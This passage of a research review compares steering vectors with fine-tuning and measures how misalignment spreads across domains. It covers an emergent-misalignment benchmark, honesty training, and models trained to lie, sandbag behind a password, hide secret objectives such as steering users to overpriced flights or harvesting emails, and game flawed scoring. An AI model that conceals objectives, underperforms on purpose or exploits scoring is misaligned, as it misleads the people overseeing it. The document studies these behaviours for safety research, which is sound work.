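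v = (1/N) Σᵢ [ a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻) ]

They then multiplied this vector by a chosen number and added it to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. A positive number strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. They used lettered answers, so the two texts in each pair differed by a single token. With full written answers, the vector would probably also reflect any consistent difference in length.

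In the two-term example, steering is like raising g directly, because it makes the same addition on every subject. It might therefore generalise better than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with the fine-tuning runs described earlier, which used the same lettered data as the vectors. The table compares fine-tuning with steering towards each behaviour. Accuracy is the share of held-out questions on which the fine-tuned model picked the matching letter, and the free-text columns give GPT-4's scores out of 10.

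| Behaviour | Accuracy after SFT | Free text: original model | Free text: steering | Free text: SFT | Free text: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 84% | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 96% | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 100% | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 100% | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 90% | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
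| Sycophancy | 44% | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 100% | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

(The survival row runs against its name, because GPT-4's instructions gave high scores for accepting shutdown.)

Fine-tuning on letters moved the written answers further than steering did on five of the seven behaviours. Steering did better on immediate reward and on sycophancy, where fine-tuning had already failed on the letters. When the aim was to reduce each behaviour, fine-tuning did better on four of the seven. These comparisons used a steering multiplier of 1. The researchers had tried larger multipliers but kept the range small because strong steering made the text worse.

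Even so, they suggest that steering may generalise better out of distribution than basic fine-tuning, because it acts on representations the model already has. They base this on the finding that adding the vector to a fine-tuned model improved free text more than multiple-choice answers. This is fairly weak support because, after fine-tuning, the model already gave the matching letter a probability of at least 0.93 on four behaviours, which left little room for improvement on multiple choice. The researchers also mention that a loss penalising the opposite answer might improve their fine-tuning method, which they had not tuned. "Out of distribution" here means a change from letters to prose, and the experiment did not test whether either method carries a behaviour from one subject to another.

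### Whether steering has generalised better since

The claim has not held up as a general rule. Later studies differ too much in their data and tests to settle the matter, and most of them find steering more dependent on the model and the setting than the 2023 results suggested. (The results for honesty come with the evidence on honest answers.)

*Open Character Training* compared the two approaches on 11 personas, including a loving and a sarcastic one, in three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Training began with DPO, with a larger model's in-character answers as the chosen responses and the trained model's own plain answers as the rejected ones. The loss also included a small SFT term on the chosen answers. A second stage applied SFT to conversations and self-descriptions written by the model from the first stage. The researchers then told each model to drop any role-play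 and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the persona. On average, the classifier did so best for the trained models. Steering did well on this test with Llama and Gemma but poorly with Qwen. A judge model found the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% of comparisons on Llama, 82% on Gemma and 94% on Qwen.

That result reflects the training as a whole, since DPO and SFT both contributed. To separate the two stages, the researchers had the original model write an ordinary first answer, then gave the trained model the prompt "Tell me more" and had it continue. On Qwen, the classifier's score for recognising the persona, from 0 to 1, was 0.66 after DPO alone and 0.86 after both DPO and SFT. The gains from adding SFT were smaller on the other two models. SFT also added more training on new data, so the change of loss may not explain the gains.

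The best evidence for steering comes from Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, who tried to make four models express particular emotions and personality traits. Some of their best emotion results on Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Open answers showing the emotion | Multiple-choice self-reports naming it | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
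| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

Steering and SFT did equally well on open answers, though SFT produced better text. Steering did much better on self-reports. On extraversion, SFT and DPO changed answers to a personality questionnaire more than they changed writing style or open answers about situations. A steering vector applied to only a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on both writing style and open answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems not to carry over from one format to another, but the best runs in the table used different datasets for each method, so the data may explain part of the ranking. Plain prompting beat all of these methods, at least while the prompt was present.

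Evidence from steering alone is less encouraging. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors to make models acknowledge a cue in the question when they wrote out their reasoning. The size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset a vector was applied to, and much less on the one it came from. On Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from every dataset worked on one set of science questions, but steering was not consistently effective on any other dataset. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the effects of steering differed greatly between types of behaviour. Trait expression rose and then fell as steering grew stronger, and how well a vector separated the paired examples did not predict whether it would work. Adding the same vector to every prompt therefore does not produce a uniform change in behaviour,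 so the comparison with g in the two-term example overstates how consistently steering works.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that the effects of its vectors depended strongly on context. It concludes that fine-tuning is the more reliable choice for broad changes at present, though it bases this partly on other researchers' fine-tuning results. Outside personality, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared SFT with steering on a logic task, using Qwen 2.5 7B. SFT scored higher in English (98.6 against 95.0) and in low-resource languages (70.1 against 65.3), but slightly lower in high-resource languages (84.6 against 85.4).

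A vector can also change behaviour that its name doesn't suggest. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards high agreeableness and conscientiousness. The model gave unsafe answers to 81.8% of the safety test prompts, compared with 3.8% when a system prompt described the same personality at a matched strength. The conscientiousness vector pointed away from the activation direction associated with refusing, which may partly explain the result. On one Gemma and two Qwen models, steering produced average unsafe rates of only 3.5 to 10.8% across all personas. The study didn't include fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether training on the same traits would have been safer.

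Steering and fine-tuning may also change a model's internal processing in different ways. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to give a model hidden facts, for example that "City 12345" stands for London. The trained vectors had little similarity to those found by subtracting activations, and repeating the training from a different random start produced a different vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves, for a simplified layer, that steering and fine-tuning can each produce changes the other cannot. In its experiments, training both together worked better than the best result from either alone.

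## Measuring and predicting transfer between domains

In the two-term example, transfer depended on how much of the change was general and how much was specific to housing. Researchers can't measure that split directly in a real model, so they train models, test them on several subjects and compare the behaviour rates. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with well over a thousand training runs and found that, for a given pair of subjects, the rate on the trained subject usually predicts the rate on the other fairly well.

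### The experiment

The training questions do not ask for bad behaviour. In one example, a beginner at skateboarding asks which trick to try first, and the target answer recommends trying large stair sets without protective gear. For unsafe behaviour, the researchers trained models on either medical advice or extreme sports. They tested each model on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice, which gives ten pairs of training and test domains. For sycophancy, they trained on either legal or medical questions and tested on the other and on finance, security and sport, which gives eight more pairs.

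The researchers used five open models: Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from the other four. A standard run made one pass through 2,048 examples. On every model, they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². On the larger Qwen model, they also varied the number of examples, the number of passes, the batch size and the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256.

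A Qwen model judged the answers, using separate criteria for each unsafe-advice domain. For instance, the medical criteria count omitting a necessary caution as unsafe, while the cooking criteria don't mention omissions. A rate of 40% in cooking therefore doesn't mean quite the same as 40% in medicine. The number of test questions also varied, from 85 on social advice to 396 on DIY.

### The probit line

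Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line fitted to raw rates can predict values outside that range. The usual remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, and probits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correspond to rates of about 69%, 84% and 93%. Rates below 50% have negative probits.

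Mukherjee and colleagues fitted this line for each pair of domains:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

The slope b is the change in the out-of-domain probit per unit change in the in-domain probit. The intercept a is the out-of-domain probit when the in-domain rate is 50%. Since a rate of zero has no finite probit, the researchers calculated the rate for k unsafe answers out of n as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). A model with no unsafe answers to 256 questions therefore gets a rate of 0.2%, which has a probit of about −2.9.

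The method comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted classifiers' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on images from a new source. For many pairs of image sources, thousands of models fell along nearly straight lines after the transform, and tuning, longer training or more data only moved a model along its line. One exception was tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, where models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

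The two-term example suggests why fine-tuning might produce a line too. There, each training step moved the log-odds for other subjects half as far as those for housing, so at every stage of training

log-odds(other) = −0.693 + 0.5 × log-odds(housing)

Longer training moves the model further along this line. The slope is the share of the change that is general, and it rises to 0.8 when the general feature counts double. Log-odds and probits stretch the scale in much the same way, and Miller and colleagues found that both gave far straighter trends than raw accuracy. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't explain why models from different developers should share a line.

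### How well the line predicts

The five models mostly share a line. R² is the proportion of the variation in the out-of-domain probits that a fitted line accounts for. With all five models pooled, it was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of the main analysis (the ten unsafe pairs and the four with sycophancy training on legal questions). When a line was fitted to each model separately, the median R² was 0.93 for unsafe answers and 0.97 for sycophancy.

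These R² values somewhat overstate how well the line fits. R² depends on the range of the data as well as the size of the errors, and a sweep over six orders of magnitude in learning rate includes runs where the model learns almost nothing and runs where it learns the behaviour thoroughly. A line through these two groups can have a high R² even if it fits the runs between them poorly.

As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, leaving out each model in turn and using all 18 pairs. An R² of zero here means that the predictions did no better than the held-out model's own average, and a negative value means that they did worse.

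| | Unsafe answers | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (model and domain pair) | 50 | 40 |
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with negative R² | 7 | 0 |
| Median error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

The prediction errors in percentage points are almost the same for the two behaviours, so the gap in R² probably reflects how widely the rates varied more than how accurate the predictions were. Holding out both Qwen models together raised the errors only to about 11 points.

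OLMo was the main exception. When the researchers trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. For transfer from extreme sports to cooking, the line fitted to the other models predicted OLMo with an R² of −6.81. The R² was so low because OLMo's rates in cooking hardly varied, which made even a moderate error of 14.3 points large by comparison.

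An error of ten points is small enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 50%, but far too large to show that a harmful behaviour stays below 5%. Developers also have to fit the line separately for each pair of domains, which means measuring the out-of-domain rate over several training runs before predicting it for the next one. For example, a developer with a bank of housing questions cannot use the line to predict behaviour on bereavement until someone has tested models on bereavement.

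### What a smaller slope does

When the researchers trained only three layers of each model on medical advice and tested on DIY, the slope was 0.63 for the bottom three layers, which process the text first, and 0.37 for the top three. Suppose, for illustration, that both lines have an intercept of −0.5. The probit of an in-domain rate of 80% is 0.84, so the predictions are

bottom layers: −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84 = 0.03, a rate of about 51%

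top layers: −0.5 + 0.37 × 0.84 = −0.19, a rate of about 43%

The same calculation at other in-domain rates gives:

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

If the intercepts are equal, the lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%, where the probit is zero. Below that rate, the line with the smaller slope gives more of the behaviour in other domains. A slope alone therefore doesn't show which training method spreads a behaviour less. That requires comparing rates in other domains between models that have learned the behaviour equally well.

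Mukherjee and colleagues also made this comparison, matching 302 pairs of runs, one on the bottom layers and one on the top, whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Over all 1,450 comparisons, the out-of-domain rate was lower for the top layers by a median of only 2 points. Among the 376 in which both runs had an in-domain rate of at least 50%, the median difference was 28 points, and the top layers had the lower rate in 94% of cases. The illustrative lines are never more than about 19 points apart, so the real intercepts must often differ as well, or the slopes must differ by more in other pairs of domains. About three quarters of the matched runs used the larger Qwen model, and one matched pair could contribute up to five comparisons, so this is weaker evidence than 1,450 independent results would be.

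### Moving along the line and changing its slope

Learning rate, training duration and the number of examples mostly move a model along its line, so the behaviour becomes more or less common in both domains together. A developer who lowers the learning rate to stop unsafe advice from spreading from medicine to DIY also gets less of it in medicine. Training harder on the bank should also raise the rate elsewhere, which helps a developer who wants transfer.

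LoRA rank and weight decay had little effect on the slope either. Across the five test domains for unsafe medical training, slopes differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and by at most 0.13 between weight-decay settings. The weight-decay comparison was a limited test, because even the strongest setting, 0.1, shrinks the weights by only about 0.1% over the 128 steps of a standard run at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Much stronger decay, or decay towards the original weights instead of towards zero, might have a different effect.

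The choice of layers had a much larger effect on unsafe behaviour. Training only the top layers gave a lower slope than training only the bottom layers in all ten pooled pairs and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. On the larger Qwen model, training only the top three layers gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning in all ten pairs, with a median difference of 0.28. Training only the bottom layers sometimes spread the behaviour more than full fine-tuning. When OLMo was trained on medical advice and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the bottom layers, 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.69 for the top layers.

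The judge does not seem to be responsible for this pattern. The researchers also trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. They scored the answers by word overlap with reference answers, and slopes again fell as they trained layers closer to the top.

Nobody has a good explanation yet. The features behind broad behaviour may be easier to change in some layers than in others. But when the researchers added a steering vector for unsafe advice at one layer at a time, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The context of training may also matter. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model to behave under a given system prompt as it does by default, fine-tuning under that prompt spread more widely in all nine conditions.

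### Why sycophancy differs

For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. With either bottom or top layers, the out-of-domain rate was about equal to the in-domain rate, so a model that flattered users about law flattered them about as often about money. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily, so that training affects new subjects as if they were part of the training domain. In the two-term example, nearly all of the change would be general.

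The test questions may also have been closer to the training questions than their subjects suggest. All the sycophancy questions came from one source, and in the published examples on law and medicine, a user gives a first name and then states a mistaken belief, introduced by "I believe that". A model could learn to agree with whatever follows those words, on any subject. For unsafe advice, a Qwen model generated new questions on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social matters, so these probably differed from the training questions in wording as well as in subject. Testing the sycophantic models on questions that imply a mistaken belief without stating it would help to show whether the shared wording explains the transfer between subjects.

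The experiment covered two undesirable behaviours, unsafe advice and sycophancy, and the results about layers differed between them. It is unknown whether caring would behave more like unsafe advice or more like sycophancy.

### Controls and held-out subjects

The line relates two behaviour rates, so it can be no more reliable than the tests that measure them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled tests so far. It introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment with 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets each.

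Their data files use the format of a paired question bank, with one field for an aligned answer and one for a misaligned answer. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they trained one model on the misaligned field and a control on the aligned field, with the same questions and settings. The thirteenth dataset is insecure code, and its control shares fewer than 5% of its prompts.

They measured each behaviour before and after training, and expressed the change as a fraction of the room left for it to rise:

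shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 70% to 82% has moved 12 of the 30 points available, a shift of 0.4. Averaged over all behaviours, models and datasets, the shift was 0.233 for misaligned answers and −0.023 for the controls. The near-zero average for the controls makes it unlikely that the questions or fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment.

The control can change the conclusion for individual results. The controls became less deceptive than the original models, with a mean shift of −0.114, compared with 0.429 after training on misaligned answers. The content of the answers therefore made a difference of 0.543, which a comparison with the original model alone would have understated. Such a comparison can also overstate the effect. Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.275 after training on *secure* code, so without the control, all of its misalignment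 after training on insecure code would have seemed to result from the insecurity.

Domingues and colleagues also removed questions on subjects that the training data covered. For example, a model's response to a request for malware is weak evidence of how far the effects of training on insecure code spread. Where a dataset directly trained one of the eight behaviours, they left that behaviour out of the overall score. Leaving it out suits a study of leakage, but a study of transfer needs a separate score for the trained behaviour on untrained subjects.

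### When too few questions remain

Domingues and colleagues labelled each question with one of 14 subjects or "other", and excluded every test question on a subject that appeared even once in the training data. Three of the 4,992 examples in their hallucination dataset concern careers, so they excluded all career questions from the test. Because the dataset covers all 14 subjects, only 23 of the 400 hallucination questions remained, all labelled "other". For the sycophancy dataset, 71 of 400 questions remained, 52 of them about mathematics.

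If each question counts as one independent observation, the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n questions is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 23, the margin is 0.204, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 70%. The margin is 12 points for 71 questions, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. The researchers left any behaviour with fewer than 100 remaining questions out of the overall score, and they describe their results on the sets of 23 and 71 questions as a coarse check.

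A developer with limited computing power gains more from new questions than from sampling more answers to the same ones. Domingues and colleagues drew ten answers to each question. The margin for 23 questions would fall from 20 points to 6.5 if these were as varied as answers to ten different questions, but it would stay at 20 if the model always behaved the same way on a given question. The actual margin lies somewhere in between.

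In the caring bank described earlier, the two held-out subjects, exams and bereavement, have 50 questions each. This gives a margin of error of 14 points for each subject, or 10 for both together. Using 1,000 questions on these subjects would make the estimates for them more precise, but showing that care spreads to other subjects in general requires more held-out subjects.

### Separating behaviour from damage

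A model that gives a wrong answer may be dishonest, or it may have become worse at the task. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested models on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following before and after training, and flagged any model that became more misaligned while losing more than 5 points on average. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points and had by far the largest misalignment shift (0.565), so some of that shift may reflect lost competence. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much but shifted by only 0.217. Across all runs, the strongest correlation between capability change and any of the four behaviours most exposed to this problem was −0.27.

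Domingues and colleagues left incoherent answers out of the behaviour rates, so the remaining answers may not be typical. For Qwen3 8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 points across the datasets. The researchers therefore recalculated the shifts using only questions that had scored answers both before and after training, and the ranking of results did not change.

Refusals can change the measured rate of a behaviour even when the other answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives 40 dishonest answers, 40 honest ones and 20 refusals. Its dishonesty rate is 40% if the total includes refusals and 50% if it doesn't. Domingues and colleagues included refusals for behaviours such as dangerous content, where refusing is the right response, and excluded them for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal contains nothing to check. They also reported the change in refusals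 separately.

A single score for bad behaviour can miss important changes. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open questions and report one rate. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset gave a score of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the benchmark's behaviours. The single rate was still a reasonable guide to overall misalignment, and one common dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation between models trained on the same data.

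The probit line exposes a gap in the benchmark, which lacks ordinary held-out questions on the trained subjects. Such questions would have helped to separate how much each model learned from how far the learning spread. Qwen3.8 27B had an average shift of only 0.001, but this may be because it never learned the trained behaviour, not because it resists emergent misalignment. After training on hallucinated answers, it hallucinated no more than before on the 23 remaining questions, and after training on sycophantic answers, it was no more sycophantic on the 71. Domingues and colleagues note that their LoRA setup left much of this model's unusual architecture untouched. They also used one learning rate for all eight models, so their ranking mixes differences in learning with differences in spread.

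### Judge error and training seeds

To see how much the judge's criteria matter, Mukherjee and colleagues re-scored 547,156 answers on medicine and DIY with GPT-4o, using the stricter criteria of the original study of emergent misalignment. The share rated unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, and only about one in six of the answers the first judge had rated unsafe were still rated unsafe. The rates still followed probit lines with similar slopes. The relationships between rates thus seem to depend less on the judge's criteria than the rates themselves do, but a developer should not fit a line with one judge and then apply it to another judge's scores.

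Judging errors also shrink measured differences. Suppose a judge labels 90% of caring answers as caring, but also 10% of the others. True rates of 20% and 80% would then be measured as 26% and 74%, reducing a difference of 60 points to 48. If no answers were caring, the measured rate would still be 10%, so faint leakage can't be distinguished from the judge's errors.

Domingues and colleagues compared their two judges with one human annotator, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaged over the eight behaviours, each judge's agreement with the human was about 0.6, and the judges' agreement with each other was 0.80. For deception, which shifted more than any other behaviour, the judges' agreement with the human was only 0.44 and 0.36. These figures are rough because they come from about 22 answers per behaviour, but they make the benchmark's largest result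 one of its less certain ones. The ranking of models is more certain, since it hardly changed under 15 combinations of scoring thresholds.

Neither study repeated its training runs with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. This is less of a problem for Mukherjee and colleagues, because each of their lines is based on many runs. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset. Their 95% interval for Gemma 3 12B is 0.213 to 0.225, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions. In the agent experiment described earlier, chance variation between runs was apparently enough to triple the rate of destructive actions. A developer comparing a caring run with its control should train each several times and disregard any difference smaller than the spread between repeats.

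## Training on honest answers

Honesty is harder to measure than unsafe advice or sycophancy because a false statement may be either a lie or a mistake. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model names Toronto as the capital of France, that counts as a lie. A model that names Toronto whenever anyone asks has made a mistake. The researchers chose this definition because it covers the falsehoods that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

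### Five settings in which Claude lies

In this study, Anthropic researchers looked for methods that work where nobody can check the model's answers. They therefore ruled out any training data based on knowledge of the test settings, so all five tests are meant to be out-of-domain.

| Setting | How the model lies | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a role such as campaign staffer, misstates a fact | It states the fact correctly when nothing pushes it to lie |
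| Harm Pressure | Sonnet 3.7 picks a wrong multiple-choice answer when the user mentions a harmful purpose | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Sonnet 3.7, after special training, gives a weaker model's answers to mathematics problems | It solves them when the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Sonnet 3.7, after special training, denies knowing of an instruction written in a simple code | It follows new instructions in the same code |
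| Auditing game | Claude Haiku 3.5, after special training, hides that it exploits supposed flaws in the scoring of its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes | It sometimes reveals this aim when researchers write the start of its answer |

In Harm Pressure and Password Lock, the model counted as honest on a question if its accuracy was no more than 20 percentage points below the original model's accuracy without the harmful purpose (Harm Pressure) or with the password (Password Lock). In the other three settings, a Claude judge with access to the hidden facts scored the answers.

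The training data consists of two mixes, both built on the deceptive system prompts described earlier, such as the car technician's. In the Goals mix, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and in the target answer the model admits that it does. In the Follow-up mix, the model has already deceived the user, for example by telling a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about. The user then asks whether that answer was honest, and in the target answer the model admits that it wasn't. The main training run used equal parts of both mixes.

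Across the five settings, the original models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. With both, the rate was around 80% or higher on MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. In Password Lock, the model recovered 58% of the performance it has with the password. Progress was smallest in the auditing game, although fine-tuning did better there than prompting (36% against 10%).

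Wang and colleagues point out that the Goals mix resembles MASK, presumably because both give the model a role that calls for deception. This resemblance can't explain the whole result. Even if fine-tuning had raised the MASK score from 0% to 100%, that alone would have raised the average over five settings by only 20 points, and the average rose by 25.

For Harm Pressure, the researchers kept only questions that Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly when the user mentioned a harmful purpose, so its honesty rate starts at 0% and almost any change to the model could increase it. Any further training might also weaken the lying that had been trained into the other three models. The researchers therefore fine-tuned baseline models on code, ordinary instructions or web text, and honesty training had a clearly larger effect. These baselines differ from the honesty data in their questions as well as their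 answers. A closer control would train a second model on denials in response to the same questions, which a paired bank makes easy.

It is also unclear whether the wrong answers in Password Lock are lies. When the model wrote the user's next message, it called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time.

Steering raised honesty less than fine-tuning did. The researchers built the steering vector from a single pair of answers, a confession and a denial that followed the same system prompt. Adding random noise to the activations helped only in Password Lock, where it worked extremely well. Fine-tuning on honest answers while steering towards dishonesty, so that the model would have to compensate, did no better than prompting.

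The researchers also tried to confine honesty to a special mode marked by a tag, hoping that the assistant's habit of lying wouldn't carry over to it. But the model still sometimes lied in the special mode, and training that mode also made the ordinary assistant more honest.

An auditor who can verify a confession may not need fine-tuning. In every setting except Secret Side Constraint, four answers sampled with the best honesty prompt included at least one honest answer more often than a single answer from the fine-tuned model was honest.

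### Whether the honest content was responsible

Lies that researchers have trained into a model may be unusually easy to remove. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. When asked about Falun Gong or the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Qwen3 models often say false things or refuse to answer, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information.

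The test used 90 questions that Qwen3 32B tended to answer badly, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and noted which facts it mentioned or contradicted. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on various honesty datasets, including the Goals and Follow-up mixes. The smaller model's ten answers to each question revealed 26% of the facts before training and 73% after training on the best dataset. Because none of the honesty data concerned the censored topics, the additional facts must have come from the model itself.

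However, training on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. One explanation is that any fine-tuning on chat data weakens the censorship, which might also be why the honesty data worked. When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with new ones written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, the improvement disappeared. Honesty scores decreased according to the study's main text, but were similar to the original model's according to the appendix.

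This counts against the idea that any chat data would work, because only the answers had changed. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's original answers, which a Western model wrote, may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. If so, this is another case of a trait passing from the model that wrote the answers to the models trained on them. But the two sets of answers may also have differed in length and style, and a longer answer can mention more facts.

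Having a Western author can't fully explain the honesty data's effect, because honesty answers written by Qwen, a Chinese model, generally worked better than those written by Claude. The best dataset consisted of Qwen's judgements of whether an earlier reply had been honest. The honesty data also did better than ordinary chat data from Alpaca, so the honest content probably helped. The comparison doesn't show by how much, since the two kinds of data differ in far more than honesty.

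Prompting was similarly puzzling, in that 16 truthful answers to factual questions in the prompt made the models more honest, but random chat answers also helped noticeably. The researchers suggest that a long conversation may weaken the censorship regardless of what the conversation contains.

Steering was again not among the most effective methods. A steering vector built from one pair of answers improved honesty about as much as one built from 306 pairs, so using a single pair probably doesn't explain steering's weaker results in Anthropic's study.

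### Making mistakes and admitting them

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) starts with 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Its method, self-report fine-tuning, uses both answers by putting each question in two training conversations. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model answers incorrectly and says no to the same question from the user. The loss covers the first answers as well as the admissions, so the training teaches GPT-4.1 both to make mistakes and to admit them.

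The researchers then tested the model in a very different situation, where a system prompt gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. One objective was to book at least 90% of flights with American Airlines despite the higher fares, and another was to obtain the user's email address. After a task of 20 to 150 turns, the researchers asked the model about its objectives. They scored detection using F1, which is 1 if the model admits every hidden objective and never admits one it doesn't have. On the most direct question, F1 rose from 0 to 0.98 after training. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

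The question's wording made a large difference. When the question was whether the model was doing anything that could cause harm, F1 was only 0.32, partly because some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, aren't obviously harmful.

Training the model to make mistakes was essential. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers as context and trained only on the admissions, the model revealed no details on any task. As in the two-term example, training on an answer that the model already gives with near certainty changes the model very little. Before this training, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether a supplied answer was true in about 98% of cases. Training it to give false answers, without any admissions, reduced this to about 73%. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less likely to admit errors accurately, which leaves more for training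 on the admissions to correct.

For the training to transfer well, the admissions also had to match what the model believed. For another dataset, the researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently answered wrongly. Training the model to say, correctly, that its usual answer was false mostly eliminated the transfer. Training it to say that the answer was true restored much of the transfer. A developer who fills an honest field from an answer key should therefore check which questions the model gets wrong, because the correct answers to those contradict what the model believes.

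A system prompt in the training data could also block the transfer. When the prompt told the model to admit its mistakes, the trained model revealed no details on two of the four tasks. A prompt describing a broadly honest assistant increased disclosure on two tasks.

The method has serious side effects. On 400 held-out factual questions, the trained model gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 1% for the original. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed the system prompt in 61% of cases, down from 72%. This complicates the main result, because a model that reveals a secret objective is also disobeying its system prompt. Li and colleagues think that weaker obedience contributed to the disclosures but probably doesn't fully explain them. Their tests couldn't isolate its effect.

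A developer can avoid these side effects by using the trained model only as a separate copy for interrogation. The researchers gave this copy transcripts of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out and questioned it as if it had done them itself. F1 on the most direct question was still 0.90, although the copy revealed fewer details of the objectives.

### Admitting the model's own mistakes

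In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to preserve factual accuracy by training on mistakes the model already makes. They had GPT-4.1 answer each exam question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They built one training set from wrong answers the model had given, which they call on-policy, and another from wrong options it had never chosen, which they call off-policy. Li and colleagues had used "on-policy" differently, for any mistake the model produces itself, even if training taught it to.

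The change did preserve accuracy. On factual questions that the original model could answer, the on-policy model was wrong 11% of the time and the off-policy model 48%. But the on-policy model's honesty transferred less well, and the gap grew as the tests moved further from the training data:

| Test, from nearest to furthest | On-policy training | Off-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an answer supplied by the researchers | Reliable | Reliable |
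| The same, with instructions to defend the answer | Still works | Still works |
| The same, with instructions to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake | 5 | 48 |
| Admit a hidden objective when asked directly | Much weaker | Near the maximum |
| Reveal the objective in response to open questions | Unreliable | Reliable |

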